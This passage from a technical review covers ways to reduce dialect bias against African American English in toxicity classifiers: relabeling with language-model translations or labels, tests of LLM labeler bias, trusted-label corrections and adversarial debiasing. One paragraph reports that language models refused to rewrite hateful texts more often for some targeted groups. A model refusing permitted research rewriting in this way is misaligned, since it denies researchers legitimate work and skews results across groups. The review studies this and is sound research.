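Zhou and colleagues compared relabeling with methods that leave every label as it is. One of them, Learned-Mixin, trains two models together. The first sees only the feature that causes the bias, in this case the estimated dialect, and the second sees the whole text. Training adjusts their combined prediction:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + g × log b)

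Here p is the second model's prediction, b is the first model's, and g is a learned weight that depends on the text. Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The first model already accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, so the second is less likely to learn it. After training, only the second model is used.

The other methods discard two thirds of the training data. AFLite repeatedly removes the examples that very simple classifiers get right, on the theory that such examples contain misleading shortcuts. DataMaps tracks a model's confidence in each example's given label during training. Examples are easy if confidence stays high, hard if it stays low, and ambiguous if it keeps changing. DataMaps-Hard is a classifier trained only on the hard examples.

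| Method | FPR on AAE | F1 | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.84% | 92.33 | 12.61% | 7.24% | 5.37 |
| Learned-Mixin | 16.07% | 92.26 | 12.55% | 7.50% | 5.06 |
| Random third of the data | 16.67% | 92.18 | 13.24% | 8.28% | 4.96 |
| AFLite | 16.84% | 91.94 | 11.64% | 7.32% | 4.33 |
| DataMaps-Hard | 13.71% | 92.61 | 11.67% | 6.36% | 5.31 |
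| Relabeled data | 12.69% | 91.64 | 10.60% | 6.93% | 3.67 |

DataMaps-Hard compares well with relabeling in the first two columns. Its FPR on AAE is only one point higher, and its F1 is the best in the table. It also needs no translations. But it reduced flagging by about 0.9 points for both Black and white authors, so the gap between them hardly changed, while relabeling reduced flagging by 2 points for Black authors and 0.3 for white authors. Small differences in the last column mean little, since training on a random third of the data also narrowed the gap, to 4.96 points.

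The filters did little to reduce the false flagging of harmless tweets that contain swear words. DataMaps-Hard still flagged 62.0% of these tweets, compared with 65% for the original classifier. A version of Learned-Mixin aimed at swear words lowered the rate to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Zhou and colleagues did not try relabeling on this problem, and their method would not apply directly because it relies on a translation that keeps the meaning.

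They concluded that correcting the labels works better than trying to remove the bias from a model trained on wrong ones. Their results support this for dialect, though only on one dataset. They also warned strongly against using their method in practice and called it a proof of concept. GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE in training, and it could add toxic language to a translation, so that a harmless tweet keeps its toxic label. If a translation leaves out an insult, an abusive tweet can be relabeled as non-toxic. They recommended human-written translations and annotators who speak AAE.

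Later models write better, but someone still has to check their rewrites. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), for example, annotators first say whether they identify as AAE speakers. They then see each tweet beside its standard English version and judge whether the meaning is the same, partly the same or changed.

Refusals are another problem. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in harmless language. The models refused more often if the text was very toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. A relabeling method that depends on rewrites could therefore produce fewer second labels for texts about some groups than for texts about others.

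### Asking the model for the label

Many researchers now skip the rewriting and ask a language model to label the original text, as do developers of commercial systems. *Protect* (2025), which describes a safety filter for businesses, reports that a "teacher" model proposed changing some labels from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe, and that the developers audited samples of the changes.

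Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find hate speech that annotators had overlooked because it contained no slurs or threats. Most of their work went into selecting texts that might be mislabeled. Two experts and GPT-4o first assembled 500 trusted texts, half of them harmful. The researchers then trained a BERT classifier on an existing dataset and tested it on the trusted texts. For each text it got wrong, they searched the training data for the 10 most similar texts (20 for the Founta tweets) whose label matched the wrong answer, measuring similarity by the classifier's internal representations. For example, if the classifier mistakes a veiled insult for a harmless remark, the search returns the most similar training texts labeled harmless, some of which may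 also be veiled insults.

They removed these influential examples, retrained the classifier and searched again, for 3 to 16 rounds depending on the dataset. In one collection of 16,907 tweets, this identified 8,343 as influential, nearly half. GPT-4o then labeled the influential examples, and its label replaced the old one wherever the two differed, without human review.

Each classifier was trained on one of four general datasets and tested on the other three, which gives 12 comparisons. Relabeling raised F1 in only 3 of them and lowered it in 9. On three datasets of implicit hate speech, relabeling improved results in 11 of 12 comparisons. The most striking change came from the dataset in which almost half the examples were suspect. A classifier trained on its original labels caught 6% of the implicit hate in one test set, and one trained on the new labels caught 57%.

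The paper's abstract reports a gain of 12.9 points in F1, but that figure matches the result of deleting the influential examples. Relabeling them gained 9.2 points in the same test. Across all 12 comparisons on implicit hate, relabeling beat deletion seven times, lost four times and tied once. GPT-4o's labels therefore added little to the gain from finding and deleting these examples. The researchers also did not compare errors across dialects or groups, so their results show better detection of implicit hate but do not establish fairer treatment.

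In a further experiment, Almohaimeed and colleagues had GPT-4o also relabel influential examples in the test data. F1 was higher than with relabeled training data alone in 11 of 12 comparisons. They suggest that relabeling had cleaned up noisy test sets. But a classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels will tend to agree with its other labels, whether they are right or wrong, so the higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner data.

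### When the model under test chooses what to recheck

Human reviewers can break this circle, but only partly if the model decides which texts they see. The clearest example comes from HOCON34k, a dataset of comments on German newspaper sites. In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) used its 1,592 test comments to compare GPT-4o with Perspective, with OpenAI's moderation service and with an older classifier trained on HOCON34k. Some labels looked wrong to them, so they set out to correct the test set.

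GPT-4o labeled every comment three times, and the majority answer was used. This answer differed from the existing label for 314 comments. Three annotators then reviewed each of those comments independently and blind, and the majority decided the label. One comment was excluded because it lacked a judgment. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 201 of the other 313, or about 64%. They changed 137 labels to hate speech and 64 to harmless. The number of hate comments rose from 329 to 401.

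If Weber and colleagues had accepted every label from GPT-4o, they would have made 112 changes that their annotators rejected. That alone justified the review. Its results are still disputable, because the three annotators were unanimous on only 155 of the 313 comments, and three other annotators might have decided many of the rest differently.

The larger problem is that the review left out the 1,278 comments on which GPT-4o had agreed with the old label. If GPT-4o and the original annotators had both missed a veiled insult, the wrong label stayed and GPT-4o's answer still counted as correct. The review could turn GPT-4o's apparent errors into correct answers, but not the reverse. Its accuracy on the answers it had already given could therefore only rise, and it went from 1,278 of 1,592 (80%) to 1,479 of 1,591 (93%).

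Weber and colleagues reran all the systems on the corrected labels. GPT-4o's accuracy without examples in its prompt rose from 80.5% to 87.7%, which is less than these counts imply, and they do not explain the difference. On their main score, which gives extra weight to catching hate speech, the best GPT-4o version's lead over the older classifier almost doubled, from 0.054 to 0.104. They acknowledge that the selective review may have favored GPT-4o. The comparison would have been fairer if they had also rechecked the other systems' disagreements with the labels and a random sample of the comments with no disagreement.

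*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has the same limitation. Its new classifier disagreed with 597 of 1,922 labels in HateXplain. Two researchers reviewed those cases and judged 335 of the labels (56%) to be problematic. This is good evidence that HateXplain contains many doubtful labels, but it doesn't show that the classifier is more accurate than its score suggests, because the reviewers might also have found doubtful labels among the 1,325 predictions that counted as correct.

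Using a model to select which training labels people review causes a similar problem. If the model has the same bias against a dialect as the annotators, its predictions will match their wrong labels, and reviewers will never see those labels.

### Labeling under written criteria

Giving a language model explicit rules makes its labels depend less on its own idea of toxicity. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) defines a text as toxic only if it is aimed at other people and is at least mildly aggressive. Insults and swear words count one point toward aggression, and features that intensify them, such as commands and rhetorical questions, count half a point. Someone who swears about their own mistake is therefore aggressive but not toxic. The definition also excludes many AAE tweets in which words that outsiders find offensive refer to nobody in particular.

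Hou tested the rules on 400 tweets. Without the rules, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with two human annotators on 63% and 74% of the tweets. With them, it agreed with two annotators trained in the same rules on 87% and 90%. Raw agreement can be high because most tweets have the same label, so Hou also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. Kappa is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose from 0.20 and 0.28 to 0.53 and 0.61, still below the 0.75 between the two trained annotators. The human annotators were not all the same in the two conditions, so the rules may not account for the whole improvement.

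GPT-4 then labeled 1,942 posts, 295 of them in AAE, under the rules, and Hou used these to train small classifiers. One based on RoBERTa had F1 scores, averaged over toxic and harmless texts, of 0.84 and 0.86 against the trained annotators' labels. The same model trained on 2,438 tweets with their original labels scored 0.73 and 0.74. But the test labels followed the same rules as GPT-4's labels, unlike the original labels, so the higher scores show that the classifier learned the rules but are little evidence that the rules are right.

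Under the rules, a text that attacks people only by implication counts as not aimed at anyone, so it can't be labeled toxic. Labels made this way would miss much of the implicit hate that Almohaimeed and colleagues were trying to add. Written criteria make labels more consistent, but someone still has to decide which harms the criteria should cover.

### Testing the labeler for bias

Human annotators' beliefs affect their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a finding that people who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A language model would be useful for a second opinion if it did not show such patterns, and researchers have tested in several ways whether it does.

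*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), the most relevant test for dialect, compared how 19 models rated texts in AAE and in standard English. Eighteen of the 19 rated the AAE texts as more toxic, and all 19 rated them as less professional and their writers as less educated. The average difference in toxicity was small, at 0.091, compared with 0.774 for professional tone. Still, nearly all the models erred in the same direction, so a majority vote among several of them would not remove the bias. This is an argument for the older method of translating a tweet before judging it, since the classifier then rates only the translation.

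#### Assigned identities

Some researchers tell a model to answer as a member of a particular group, hoping to get the judgments that members would give. Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, tested how much this changes the labels. They had four models label the same texts twice, for example once as a Muslim annotator and once as a non-Muslim one. The comparisons covered gender, race, religion and disability. Between 1.7% and 12.4% of the labels changed, depending on the model, the identity and the dataset.

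The lowest of these figures may be mostly noise. In a more recent study, rerunning another model with the same prompt changed 2.4% of its labels. The high figures are harder to dismiss as noise, but they do not show that a model had adopted anyone's point of view. On one dataset, the topic of the sentence added to the prompt apparently mattered more than the assigned annotator's identity. Llama-3.1 matched human labels about 80% of the time when the prompt mentioned disability and about 55% of the time when it mentioned Muslims. In both cases, it made almost no difference whether the annotator was described as belonging to the group.

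#### Context and other people's opinions

*Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh et al., 2024) added different kinds of context to the prompt and measured how GPT-3.5 and the open model FLAN-T5 responded. Naming the country a post came from generally helped. FLAN-T5 agreed more with annotators from each of the five countries tested, though GPT-3.5 matched those from the United States, Britain and Australia better than those from Singapore and South Africa.

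Telling the models how someone else had labeled a post was much riskier. Human annotators labeled about 45% of the posts in one dataset as hateful by majority vote. When the prompt included a statement that a person of some gender, religion or other background had marked the post as not hateful, FLAN-T5 labeled at most 3% of the posts as hateful. GPT-3.5 was affected less, but it labeled 35% to 60% of posts as hateful after such a statement and 60% to 77% after the opposite one. Invented voting results, such as "75% of annotators" calling a post hateful, also changed the models' answers.

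If a relabeling prompt includes the existing label and asks whether it is correct, the model will tend to repeat that label, so the prompt should include the text but not its existing label.

#### Languages with less training data

Language models are less reliable annotators outside English. When Masud and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 in Hindi, 131 of 500 answers were unusable, and agreement with human labels was close to chance.

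*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) reports a larger test of 17 models on 5,000 comments in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. The models chose among six labels, such as violence, harassment and not hateful, under 21 assigned identities. None met the researchers' standard for human-like annotation, which they based on a study with 55 people. GPT-3.5 changed its label for 31% of comments when its assigned identity was a journalist rather than a non-journalist.

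Larger models were not consistently better. The small model Qwen 2.5 changed its answers between female and non-female annotators for as few as 0.86% of comments, but some of its F1 scores were only slightly above 41%, so a labeler can be stable and still be wrong most of the time. Part of the difficulty is the task itself, since the six labels overlap in meaning and accuracy improved when Hasan and colleagues reduced their number. All 17 models predate the current generation, and newer ones may do better in Bangla.

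The models' explanations were a poor guide to accuracy. Hasan and colleagues asked each model to justify its label and compared its explanation with ones written by people. The similarity scores were usually above 94%, even for models whose labels were often wrong. The researchers acknowledge that such scores tend to be high for any fluent text. Even so, a convincing justification beside each proposed label does little to help a reviewer spot the wrong ones.

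#### Harmless uses of "you"

Current models still make systematic errors as labelers, some unrelated to identity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with human raters on news comments from the Civil Comments collection. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model from Anthropic, labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but labeled it as harmless when "they" replaced "you".

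The pattern held across 1.25 million comments. Of the comments that most human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The other models had the same tendency. Even when each was limited to flagging as many comments as the human majority did, they flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

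This matters for relabeling because people use "you" most when they answer each other. In Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in the human labels it fell slightly. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would probably learn to penalize conversation. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made the distortion worse. Hou's rules could also worsen it, since they treat "you" as a sign that a text is aimed at someone, though nobody seems to have tested the combination.

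### What a small set of trusted labels can do

Overall agreement with people, which researchers often use to check a labeling model, can hide errors concentrated in some kinds of text, just as overall AUROC can. Yue and Vance found that on a sample of the comments, Haiku agreed with human raters better than Google's open model Gemma did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. Yet Haiku's labels still gave the false rise in toxicity, while Gemma's gave a slight fall, as the human labels did.

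For the same reason, correcting for a model's average error rate does not work well. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 20% of harmless AAE tweets as toxic but only 4% of harmless WAE tweets, and AAE makes up a tenth of the harmless tweets. The average error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%, so a correction based on it is far too small for AAE and too large for WAE. When Yue and Vance applied the textbook correction to Haiku's labels, the false rise grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

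A better approach is to pay for a small number of careful labels and use them directly. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, studied how to train a classifier on such a mixture. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments from Civil Comments and called these clean. For another 878,620 comments, they replaced the human labels with the predictions of partly trained networks, which had exaggerated biases against identity groups. They then compared several ways of training a classifier:

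| Training method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clean labels only | 94.2–94.3% |
| All labels, treated alike | 94.2–94.3% |
| All labels, with separate outputs for clean and biased ones | 94.7% |
| All labels first, then further training on the clean ones | 94.9% |

Training on only the clean labels, which made up 5% of the total, gave about the same result as training on all the labels and treating them alike. Further training on the clean labels helped most, but the gains depend on how inaccurate the other labels are. When Nanda and colleagues raised the biased labels' agreement with the human ones from 95% to 95.5%, the advantage of further training over treating all labels alike shrank from 0.6 points to 0.1.

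The effect on bias was less encouraging. BPSN AUC, which is low when a classifier scores harmless comments about a group too high, improved along with overall AUROC. But under every method, harmless comments that mentioned an identity group still scored higher than other harmless comments about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased classifier. Training on clean labels alone gave the best result on this measure, by a tiny margin. The clean labels were ordinary crowd judgments with their own biases, and a training method can't be expected to remove a bias that its trusted labels contain. Labels meant to correct a bias against AAE should therefore come from people who know the dialect, as Zhou and colleagues recommended.

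Trusted labels can also measure what a model's labels get wrong, provided that chance decides which texts people check. Yue and Vance's method uses the model to make some texts more likely to be chosen, such as those that are hard to predict, but it records the probability for each. The human labels then correct the model's total:

corrected total = model's total + sum over checked texts of (human label − model's label) ÷ probability of being checked

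Suppose a model labels 3,000 of 10,000 AAE tweets as toxic. People check 500 tweets chosen at random, or 1 in 20, and find 60 fewer toxic tweets among them than the model did. The corrected total is 3,000 − 60 × 20 = 1,800. This estimate is right on average however biased the model is, because the sample can also include texts on which the model agrees with the old label. The review of the German comments left such texts out. In Yue and Vance's tests, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity.

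This method corrects totals but does not identify which unchecked labels are wrong. A developer can use it to see whether relabeling has left too many toxic labels in one dialect or removed too many. The 500 checked tweets can also serve as independent test data for the retrained classifier, as long as nobody uses them for training.

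## Adversarial debiasing of toxicity classifiers

Unlike relabeling, which corrects the data and then trains a classifier in the usual way, adversarial debiasing keeps the original labels, including the doubtful ones, and changes the training so that the classifier relies less on dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) wanted to avoid the cost of new annotations. They also argued that even with perfect labels, a classifier could learn to associate African American English (AAE) with abuse, because the two often occur together in the training data.

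### Encoder, classifier and adversary

The model has three parts:

- The encoder, H, turns a text x into a list of numbers, its representation H(x).
- The toxicity classifier, C, predicts the toxicity label y from the representation.
- The adversary, D, predicts the dialect z from the same representation.

Each training text therefore needs a dialect label as well as a toxicity label. Xia and colleagues knew of no tweets with both, so they estimated dialect with the statistical model that Sap's group had used. They counted a tweet as AAE if the model assigned AAE a probability of at least 80%. After training, a platform runs only the encoder and the toxicity classifier, and needs neither the adversary nor dialect labels.

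Training reduces a loss, written L below. For an ordinary label, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

### Alternating training

Xia and colleagues trained the parts in turn:

1. Train the encoder and toxicity classifier together, ignoring the adversary, to minimize L(C(H(x)), y).
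2. Freeze the encoder and train the adversary to recognize dialect, minimizing L(D(H(x)), z).
3. Freeze the adversary and train the encoder and toxicity classifier to minimize α × L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) × L(D(H(x)), 0.5).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Xia and colleagues did this for ten rounds, with two passes through the data for each step.

In step 3, the target of 0.5 replaces the true dialect. If q is the probability of AAE according to the adversary, its loss is

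L(q, 0.5) = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q).

This value is lowest, at 0.69, when q is 0.5, and rises to 1.20 when q is 0.9 or 0.1. The encoder therefore does best when its representations lead the adversary to assign equal probability to both dialects, rather than to predict the wrong one.

The weight α balances the two goals. Xia and colleagues used 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on hiding dialect. For example, if a tweet has a toxicity loss of 0.2 and the adversary gives it a 0.9 probability of being AAE, the total loss is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.15. If a change to the encoder lowers that probability to 0.5 but doubles the toxicity loss to 0.4, the total falls to 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.68, so training favors the change. The right weight is hard to find. With a large α, the model overfitted and its accuracy on new tweets dropped sharply. With an α near zero, it did badly even on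 the training tweets.

### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal trains all three parts at once. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in 2015 to help models cope with new kinds of data, and others later applied it to fairness. It places an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation on unchanged, but when the training signal (the gradient) travels back from the adversary to the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −λ. With a step size η, each part changes as follows:

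- Adversary: new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the dialect loss
- Toxicity classifier: new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the toxicity loss
- Encoder: new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the toxicity loss − λ × gradient of the dialect loss)

Training updates the adversary's weights to reduce the dialect loss, while the minus sign in gradient reversal makes the encoder's weights move to increase it. This is different from pushing the adversary's predicted probability toward 0.5, because the loss keeps growing as the probability assigned to the correct dialect falls below 0.5. For a tweet in African American English (AAE), the loss is 0.69 when the adversary assigns AAE a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 when it assigns 0.1. Gradient reversal can therefore produce an adversary that systematically swaps the two dialects rather than one that can't distinguish them.

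A larger λ puts more pressure on the encoder, but it can ruin performance on the main task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used reversal on a classifier that predicts whether a tweet is positive or negative. At λ = 5, its accuracy never rose above chance (50%).

### Which kind of fairness the adversary enforces

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, described a general version in which the adversary sees the classifier's prediction instead of its internal representation. What else the adversary sees determines which kind of fairness the training enforces:

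- If it sees only the prediction, the training pushes toward demographic parity, meaning that predictions are independent of group. A classifier would then flag the same share of tweets in each dialect.
- If it also sees the true label, the training pushes toward equalized odds. The adversary can already learn from the label that one group has more toxic texts, so the classifier only has to avoid revealing anything further.
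- If it trains only on harmless texts, the training pushes toward an equal false positive rate (FPR).

Their method also changes the classifier's update. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss and a the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's weights. The classifier then moves against

g − (projection of g onto a) − α × a.

The projection is the part of g that lies along a. Without it, a step that improves the predictions could also help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder, and its α is separate from the α in Xia's loss.

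Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing on US census records, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates of men and women became nearly equal. The false positive rate fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men but rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women. Equalized odds permits this because it only requires error rates to match across groups.

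They also called the training "often touchy" because poor settings quickly made it diverge. Their first attempts often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until they increased α gradually during training.

### Results on two collections of tweets

Xia and colleagues trained classifiers on the Founta tweets and on about 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2017, labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They compared each adversarial classifier with an ordinary one of the same design. They also ran both on 20,000 tweets from a collection associated with African American users, and assumed none were toxic.

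| | Founta, ordinary | Founta, adversarial | Davidson, ordinary | Davidson, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.18% | 80.27% | 91.90% | 90.68% |
| F1, averaged over labels | 66.15 | 66.80 | 75.15 | 76.05 |
| AAE test tweets, FPR for "offensive" | 20.94% | 17.69% | 38.27% | 42.59% |
| AAE test tweets, FPR for "hate" | 3.23% | 2.60% | 0.70% | 2.06% |
| African American users, FPR for "offensive" | 16.44% | 14.29% | 23.68% | 24.34% |
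| African American users, FPR for "hate" | 5.03% | 4.52% | 0.28% | 0.83% |

On the Founta data, the method removed about 16% of the false "offensive" labels on AAE tweets and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Zhou's relabeling removed about a quarter, though with a different classifier. The method also helped on the separate 20,000 tweets, which suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on the Founta annotators' labels. Xia and colleagues did not report the FPR for white-aligned English (WAE), so it is unclear how much of the gap between dialects closed. They also did not report the share of abusive AAE tweets that the new classifier missed.

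On the Davidson data, all of these false positive rates rose. Xia and colleagues found that annotators had labeled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set as toxic, compared with 71% in the Founta test set. That left only 49 non-toxic AAE tweets on which the method could show an improvement. With so few tweets, a rise of 4.32 points means about two more errors, and they concluded that the test set was too small to be representative.

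The training data is a more likely explanation for the method's failure than a small test set, because the method also failed on the 20,000 other tweets. If nearly all the AAE tweets in the training data are labeled toxic too, the classifier sees hardly any examples of harmless AAE. The adversary can't make up for this, because it penalizes traces of dialect without indicating which AAE tweets are harmless. Dialect and toxicity are also almost the same signal in such data, so an encoder that removes information about dialect loses much of the information about toxicity.

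Even on the Founta data, the method did not fully remove dialect information. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 6 to 10 percentage points during training on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. Training beyond six to eight passes also sharply reduced the toxicity classifier's accuracy. Using several adversaries further lowered dialect prediction accuracy but did not reliably lower the false positive rate.

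### Balancing the labels across dialects

Xia's encoder was a small network. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tried both training schemes with RoBERTa, a much larger encoder pretrained on a large amount of text. They wrote the report in December 2020 and posted it in 2025.

They used the Founta tweets but left out many of the WAE ones to represent both dialects equally. The first training set kept each dialect's original mix of labels, in which AAE had a higher share of abusive tweets and WAE had a higher share of normal ones. For the second, they selected WAE tweets so that both dialects had the same mix. The table gives the share of test tweets that each classifier wrongly labeled abusive or hateful.

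| Label mix in training | Method | Accuracy | Wrongly "abusive", AAE | Wrongly "abusive", WAE | Wrongly "hateful", AAE | Wrongly "hateful", WAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary training | 80.1% | 8.9% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Original | Alternating | 81.4% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Original | Gradient reversal | 80.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Same in both dialects | Ordinary training | 77.7% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
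| Same in both dialects | Alternating | 77.0% | 8.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Same in both dialects | Gradient reversal | 74.9% | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Iftimie and Zinn call these figures false positive rates. But in their two-label version, the errors and accuracy for each dialect add up to 100%, so the figures must be shares of all tweets in that dialect, not just the harmless ones. They therefore aren't comparable with Xia's rates, and they probably understate the difference in false positive rates between dialects, because a smaller share of AAE tweets is harmless.

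Adversarial training reduced the difference between the dialects in wrong "abusive" labels only when both dialects had the same mix of labels. The difference then fell from 5.8 points with ordinary training to 3.9 with alternating training and 2.7 with gradient reversal. With the original mix, it was 4.4 points with ordinary training, 4.9 with alternating training and 4.5 with gradient reversal. A combined score for three differences between the dialects, where lower is fairer, fell from 0.307 to about 0.25 when the mix was the same, but stayed between 0.29 and 0.31 with the original mix.

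The improvement looks smaller when the wrong "hateful" labels are added. With the same mix of labels, the total for AAE went from 12.2% to 13.0% with alternating training and 12.0% with reversal, while the total for WAE rose from 7.2% to 10.5% and 8.9%, respectively. Some of these tweets were abusive ones mislabeled as hateful, so the totals overstate how many harmless tweets were affected. Still, the gap narrowed mostly because the classifiers made more mistakes on WAE. AAE speakers would have done about as well with the ordinary classifier trained on the original mix, which had a total of 11.6% and was more accurate.

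When Iftimie and Zinn merged the four labels into toxic and non-toxic, balancing the labels no longer produced this improvement. They attribute this partly to the high accuracy of the ordinary two-label classifier, which left less disparity to correct. This seriously limits the method's usefulness to a platform that only needs to decide whether to flag a comment.

### Adversary accuracy below one half

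The training worked very well if judged only by the adversary's accuracy at recognizing dialect. With the original mix of labels, that accuracy fell from 83.0% to 26.6% with alternating training and to 24.6% with gradient reversal. It fell below 35% for seven of the eight debiased classifiers in the study.

The starting figure of 83.0% is misleading, however. About 82.8% of the test tweets were in WAE, so an adversary that always predicted "WAE" would have scored almost the same. Recall, the share of a dialect's tweets that the adversary identifies correctly, is a better measure. It averaged 52.3% across the two dialects, barely above the 50% that a constant prediction gets. The ordinary encoder may have contained a lot of information about dialect, but this adversary had hardly learned to use it.

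The low figures after training are also misleading. When the adversary's accuracy was 24.6%, its average recall was 25.7%, far below chance. Reversing all its answers would give an average recall of 74.3%, so the representation still distinguished the dialects fairly well. Elazar and Goldberg likewise note of their own results that, on balanced data, a score below 50% is as informative as one equally far above it.

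Low accuracy does not always mean that the answers are reversed. With the same mix of labels in both dialects, alternating training left the adversary with an accuracy of 18.5% and an average recall of 47.1%, close to the 17.2% and 50% it would get by answering "AAE" every time. Its answers therefore gave almost no useful information about dialect, although its accuracy was even lower.

Alternating training can lead the adversary to give reversed answers, even though the target is 0.5. If the adversary gives AAE tweets a 0.49 probability of being AAE and WAE tweets a 0.51 probability of being AAE, the loss is almost as low as possible. The adversary's accuracy would be zero, however, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each answer falls.

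### Dialect information that survives training

Even if the adversary's accuracy is exactly 50% on balanced data, the encoder may still retain dialect information. Elazar and Goldberg showed this by training a second classifier, the attacker, after adversarial training. They froze the encoder and gave the attacker only the encoder's representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary, and they trained and tested it on the same tweets.

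Their main experiment used 166,000 training tweets, balanced between AAE and standard American English, and the task of predicting positive or negative sentiment. Without an adversary, an attacker recognized the dialect from the encoder's output 64.5% of the time. With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to 49.0%, apparently a complete success. A new attacker still got 56.0%, and on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training it got 59.7%. The pattern was similar for a second task and for the author's age and gender:

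| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The attacker probably recovers dialect better than the adversary because it trains on a fixed representation, for as long as it needs to. The adversary trains against an encoder that constantly changes in response to it, so the encoder can succeed by changing faster than this one adversary can adapt. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that the encoder had only memorized how to hide dialect in its training tweets, since attackers could recover dialect from those tweets too.

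To find the clues that remained, they also trained ten encoders and ten attackers and collected the tweets that at least nine attackers got right. Many contained rare spellings, such as "Bestfrand", or grammatical features of AAE, as in "Going over Bae house". Words in these tweets were significantly rarer than words in tweets that divided the attackers evenly. The encoder sees a rare word only a few times during training, so it has few chances to remove the word's association with a dialect.

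Stronger adversaries helped in some settings but never removed the information completely. On the sentiment task, five combined adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the main task could no longer be trained. Larger adversaries did not help on that task. Leakage was worse when dialect and sentiment were correlated in the training data, as dialect and toxicity are in the Founta tweets. The attacker then reached 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one, and larger adversaries raised the latter figure.

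More recent experiments on other kinds of data support the same advice. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a separate classifier could still recover considerable information about the attributes that adversarial training was meant to suppress. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It used a separate classifier to test whether a patient's recorded gender could be recovered from representations that a language model produced while summarizing health records. Adversarial training made gender harder to recover from the representation it targeted, and the summaries stayed about as good. The reduction was specific to that representation, and some attributes were harder to remove than others.

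A classifier whose representation leaks dialect may not use it, because the leaked information may have little effect on the toxicity score. Developers therefore need to train a new attacker on balanced data to check what the encoder still contains, and separately compare error rates by dialect to check how the classifier affects speakers. Iftimie and Zinn's results with the original mix of labels show why the second test matters, since the adversary's accuracy fell sharply while the error gap did not change.

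### Newer tests on groups that hate speech targets

Recent work on adversarial hate speech classifiers has mostly focused on the groups a text is about rather than the author's dialect, so the adversary predicts, for example, whether a post is about women or Muslims.

*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that an adversary only learns about groups in its training data. Its system, GetFair, passes each post's representation through a filter that removes information about the group it discusses. A second network generates the filter from the group's name, so GetFair can also make filters for groups it has never seen. In one test, the system was trained on posts about seven groups, including women, Jewish people and Black people, and tested on posts about Muslims and white people. Each group's FPR differed from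 the overall rate by only 0.28 percentage points on average. Accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 50.7% to 68.9% for five other debiasing methods. The comparison did not include an ordinary BERT classifier, so it doesn't show how much the filters reduce accuracy.

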